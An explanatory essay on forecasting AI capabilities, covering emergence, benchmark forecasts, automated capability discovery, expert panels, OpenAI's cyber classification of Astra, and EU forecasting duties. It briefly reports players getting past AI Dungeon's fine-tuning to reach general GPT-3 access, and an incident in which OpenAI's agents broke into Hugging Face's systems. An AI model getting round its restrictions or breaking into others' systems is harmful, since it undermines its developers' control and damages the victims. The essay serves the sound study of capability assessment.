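The makers of a chess program know what to test because it accepts only chess positions, but a language model accepts any text. Ganguli and colleagues argue that whole areas of competence can therefore stay unknown to developers and users until someone happens to type an input that reveals them. One of their examples is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3. Its makers had fine-tuned the model for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, which gave them general access to GPT-3.

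Ganguli and colleagues then looked for an untested ability themselves. They chose predicting whether a defendant will re-offend, a task they think nobody should give to a language model. The news organisation ProPublica had published data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, including their scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of re-offending. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models of several sizes the same kind of short descriptions of defendants that an earlier study had given to people.

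Accuracy rose with model size and reached 63% for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Racial bias grew too. Among defendants who did not re-offend, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black people 1.92 times as often as white people. For the largest model the ratio was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included race. (The model made fewer of these errors overall. With race included, it wrongly flagged 30% of the Black defendants who did not re-offend, and COMPAS wrongly flagged 45%.)

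The results Ganguli and colleagues report are mostly gradual, although they present this as a case of abrupt emergence. A forecaster with the smaller models' scores could probably have made a fair guess at the largest model's, but no one did because no one had asked the question. A better formula would not solve this problem, which has nothing to do with thresholds or scoring rules.

### The same model with other prompts and tools

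Even for an ability that has already been identified, a model's score depends on how it is prompted. A forecast of mathematics scores made before anyone knew of chain-of-thought prompting would have been too low, even if the forecaster had predicted the model itself correctly. CSET adds that tests can generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. If one tester fails to elicit an ability, another may succeed with a better prompt.

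Tools have a similar effect. MATH is a benchmark of competition problems that require a written answer, and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has commissioned forecasts of progress on it since 2021. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best score that counted in June 2023 was 69.6%, from a fine-tuned GPT-4. Weeks later, another group reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. A participant in the discussion below Steinhardt's article explained that this result should not count because the questions assume that nobody has a calculator, and a solver with one can often try a thousand possible answers and keep the one that works.

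Both scores are accurate, but they measure different things. Someone who wants to know how well a model reasons would exclude the program, while someone worried about what people can do with the model would include it. A forecast therefore has to specify the prompt and the tools as well as the ability, which is difficult when the tools do not exist yet.

Some abilities also take a long time to test. CSET describes an experiment by the RAND Corporation in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours drafting plans for biological attacks. The models did not seem to help. Trials of this kind took until almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and carry out. Nobody knows of an easier, continuous measure that would predict the scale at which the result will change.

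### Getting one model to write tests for another

If people can't think of enough tests, a model might be able to. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method in which one model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The two can be the same model. A program repeats this process thousands of times.

1. It shows the scientist a random selection from an archive of earlier tasks. At the start, the archive holds only trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting.
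2. The scientist proposes a new family of tasks and writes it as computer code, with instructions for the subject and a way of scoring the answer. It checks its own work for mistakes and adjusts the difficulty to how well the subject is doing.
3. The scientist compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is new in an interesting way.
4. The subject attempts the task several times. Consistent success goes into the archive as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

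With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks in 25 groups, from debugging code to interpreting legal texts, and cost about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues, but it failed to replace "dog" with "cat" when it also had to reverse the words of a sentence and capitalise each one.

Lu and colleagues asked people to check the results. These reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid and mostly agreed with the automatic marking, though it was slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks. That matters because developers would most want accurate marking when a model shows an unexpected ability at the edge of what models can do.

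The search was still producing new tasks after 5,000 rounds, with about a fifth of proposals passing the novelty check. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 in 46 groups, including stranger ones such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. The archive therefore depends on which scientist model writes the tasks, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several. All their tasks were single exchanges of text, which leaves out most of what an agent does.

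The method examines an existing model, so it does not forecast anything by itself, but it could supply a forecaster with the missing tests. Lu and colleagues gave the 1,330 tasks they had found with GPT-4o to Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, which did worse on almost every group of tasks, particularly problems with several steps. A developer could run such an archive of tasks on a series of models and extrapolate the scores that rise. The tasks that every model fails would be candidates for later emergence, like the BIG-Bench tasks with flat scores that Wei and colleagues listed, but the timing would be just as uncertain.

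### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

People can also forecast scores by judgement, combining trends with whatever else they know. Steinhardt's contest is a useful early record because the forecasters gave numerical forecasts. In August and September 2021, paid forecasters on the Hypermind platform gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years.

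Forecasters predicted that the best scores in June 2022 would be 12.7% on MATH, where the best score was 6.9% when they made the forecast, and 57.1% on MMLU. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. The forecasters did not underestimate progress on every benchmark, however. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on a test of video recognition, but somewhat slower on a test of whether an image model resists deliberately misleading pictures.

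The forecasters had some excuses. The researchers who reported 50.3% on MATH published on the day of the deadline, and if they had published a day later, the forecast would have looked much better. The platform also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought a wider distribution might have covered the MMLU result, but that the MATH result would very likely still have exceeded his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a separate group with a good record that did not face this limit. It had forecast MATH scores for 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

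The jump on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical material. The researchers who built MATH had seen scores rise very slowly with model size and expected progress to need new methods. They were right about the trend, but a forecaster also had to guess how soon someone would train a model specifically for mathematics, and older models' scores contain little information about that.

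One reader of Steinhardt's article suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other benchmarks soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. This would be anticipating from other cases, and it would have justified a much wider distribution for MATH. The reader admitted to making the suggestion with hindsight.

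### Better forecasts the next year

Forecasters did better for June 2023, though not on every platform. Steinhardt made his own forecasts this time, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were about right on MATH but underestimated MMLU again. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two existing models should already give 74.2%. GPT-4 later reached 86.4%.

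A separate tournament, which Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, compared AI experts with superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting events. The superforecasters initially put their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 at 55%, but by June 2023 the best score had already passed that by almost 15 points. Many of them may not have heard about Minerva in time, and they later raised their forecasts. Steinhardt concludes that the experts did better than the superforecasters, which reverses the impression he had a year earlier from casual conversations with experts. He suspects that writing down a number for a small reward made the experts think harder.

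He also checked whether his forecast had been right for the right reasons. His list of likely sources of improvement on MATH correctly included larger models and better step-by-step solutions. But he forgot that larger models would also train on more text, which pushed his forecast down, and he did not consider that the next record-holder might use less mathematical training data than Minerva, which pushed it up. Such errors can partly cancel out, so an accurate number is only weak evidence that the forecaster understood what would happen.

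### The expert panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In the first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found very wide disagreement. About half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts also fell far short of those of AI company heads.

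The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. One of these seven mathematics problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI made a claim about those equations in September 2026. If the claim covers the prize problem and mathematicians accept it, AI will have met the forecast's condition about fourteen years before the deadline.

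A shorter-range question gives a cleaner test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. It calls this the model's time horizon. In April 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

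The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months. That was roughly METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019, but the horizon had been growing faster since 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, which would bring it to about 6 hours by the end of the year. The experts may have expected a slowdown or relied on the older figure. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers another wave of the survey and also says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

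Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the same panel of experts raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. One revision is too little to establish a trend, and 11% of the participants lowered their rating by more than a point. If forecasters keep revising in one direction, though, others can reasonably expect the next revision to go the same way and adjust for it in advance.

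Some forecasts cannot be scored for a long time, so their credibility has to come from the same people's record on nearer-term questions. For example, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly a system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all desk work for at most five times the cost. If that happens, the median date is 2050.

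### Steady totals and a sudden single test

Broad measures have followed their recent trends better than single tests have. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score was growing by about 15 points a year. Extending that trend from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives about 166 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, scored 167.

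This is an impressive result for such a simple method, but it depends on which trend the forecaster extends. Epoch AI also found that growth was about half as fast before April 2024. Extending that earlier trend would have produced a forecast about 17 points too low for September 2026, an error as large as the gap between GPT-5 and Astra.

METR's horizons are harder to use as a check. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it put the Mythos preview's horizon for a 50% success rate at 16 hours or more. The trend may well have continued, but the measurements can't show whether it has. A benchmark with too few long tasks hides differences among the strongest models, just as one that every model fails hides differences among weaker models.

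Scores on a single test can rise sharply while aggregate scores rise steadily, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of game-like environments whose rules players must discover by acting, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score from a frontier model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. At its usual rate, Epoch AI's aggregate index would have risen by about 7 points over the same period.

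The ARC Prize Foundation also reported a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same day. The two scores differ because of the harness, the program that passes the state of the game to the model and returns its moves. The lower score used the foundation's standard harness, which is meant for comparing companies' models. The higher one used features that OpenAI designed for managing a long record of earlier steps. Comparing 0.5% with 99.9% therefore mixes the model's progress with the effect of the harness. Even the scores from the same harness come from different companies' models, so they do not show how much of the rise was due to scale.

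In March, the score of 0.5% gave a forecaster almost no trend to extrapolate. General knowledge of benchmarks was more useful, because enough of them had gone from near zero to high scores to suggest that this one might too. The index and the time horizon support this kind of forecast. Such forecasts resemble Hayek's pattern predictions, since they imply that the next models will do more tasks and longer ones without specifying which tasks. For example, a gain on the index can come from chemistry or chess, and an eight-hour task can be a tax calculation or a break-in.

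### How OpenAI classified Astra

A developer that can anticipate a dangerous ability but not predict it must decide how to treat the next model before the evidence is complete. OpenAI does this with its Preparedness Framework, a policy that defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as having High cyber capability as a precaution. Later models stayed at that level. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, describes the August 2026 assessment of Astra as a step up from those models.

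On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the next level, Critical. It based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Twenty-five days later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the first model at that level. To meet OpenAI's criterion for Critical, a model with the right tools and access must be able to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

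OpenAI made both announcements while measuring Astra itself, not as forecasts from small models. Three and a half weeks passed before it was willing to say that the model met the definition, which illustrates CSET's point that a model's abilities are difficult to assess even after training. OpenAI did write down the threshold in advance. Because the ability had been named, the testers knew what to look for and the company had already decided what would follow.

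The precaution delayed some of OpenAI's training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the early evidence about Astra, and an incident in July when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

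### What the EU asks developers to forecast

European regulators ask AI companies for written forecasts. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that could cause harm on the scale of a whole society, in practice those trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations. The code sets out several duties that involve the future.

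For each such risk, a company must define measurable tiers, normally based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may use surveys or estimates made jointly with other companies. It must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

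This duty is less demanding than a scaling forecast. A company has to estimate when its model will reach a named tier, not how well the model will perform afterwards, and it can give a wide range of dates. But the duty covers only named tiers, so companies don't have to forecast abilities that nobody has thought of. Samwald and colleagues address that gap with a requirement for open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties instead of working through a fixed list. Automated capability discovery would be one way to do some of this testing.

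Between forecasts, companies also commit to lighter tests at set points, which they may define by training compute, and to a fuller assessment before release. In each model's report, they describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and how its successors may differ in ability. They also gather information on general trends in compute, data and algorithms.

When a company judges whether a risk is acceptable, it has to add a safety margin. The margin should account for improvements made after testing, abilities the tests missed, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. Because past accuracy affects the margin, companies have a reason to track it. If a company's models have repeatedly passed a tier earlier than it estimated, its next margin should be wider. However, the clause on timelines does not require companies to compare their old estimates with what happened.

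### What precaution buys and what it costs

The argument for acting before the evidence is complete is mostly that missing a dangerous ability can do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. Suppose safeguards on a new model cost 2 million euros in delay and lost use, and would prevent 100 million euros of harm if the model had a dangerous ability. The safeguards are worth their cost if the chance of the ability is above 2%. A developer can know that the chance is higher than this without predicting the threshold at which the ability appears. It may be enough that the previous model came close and that scores on individual tests have risen from almost zero to more than half in six months.

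Ganguli and colleagues also argue that scaling laws make a large training run look like a safe investment, because the developer can predict roughly what loss a given budget will achieve. But the developer cannot use them to predict what harm the model will be capable of. Without outside intervention, companies therefore have strong incentives to train and release models whose abilities they do not fully know.

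However, most precautions turn out to have been unnecessary. If the chance of the dangerous ability is 5%, a developer that restricts every such model will restrict nineteen harmless ones for each dangerous one, which harms the people who would have used them. In cybersecurity, some of those people are defenders. OpenAI notes that the same abilities can strengthen defences and speed up attacks, so limiting access may leave a hospital's security staff without a tool that would have found a flaw before attackers did. The figures in the example are also invented. A real developer would have to guess both the harm and its probability, and a large enough guess at the harm can justify almost any restriction.

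Tests rarely prove that an ability is absent, so a cautious developer could say it "cannot rule out" an ability in almost every new model, and the warning would soon carry little information. The warning is more useful when the developer also states what evidence would change the classification. Similarly, Samwald and colleagues would require a company that goes ahead with a model to explain why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would stop holding.

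Competition puts pressure on all of these arrangements. A company that waits can lose customers to one that doesn't, and waiting may not make the world any safer. Some companies therefore want "marginal-risk" clauses in their safety policies, which address whether they may proceed when a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office and companies that have signed the Code discussed these clauses in July 2026. The AI Office accepted them only for exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.
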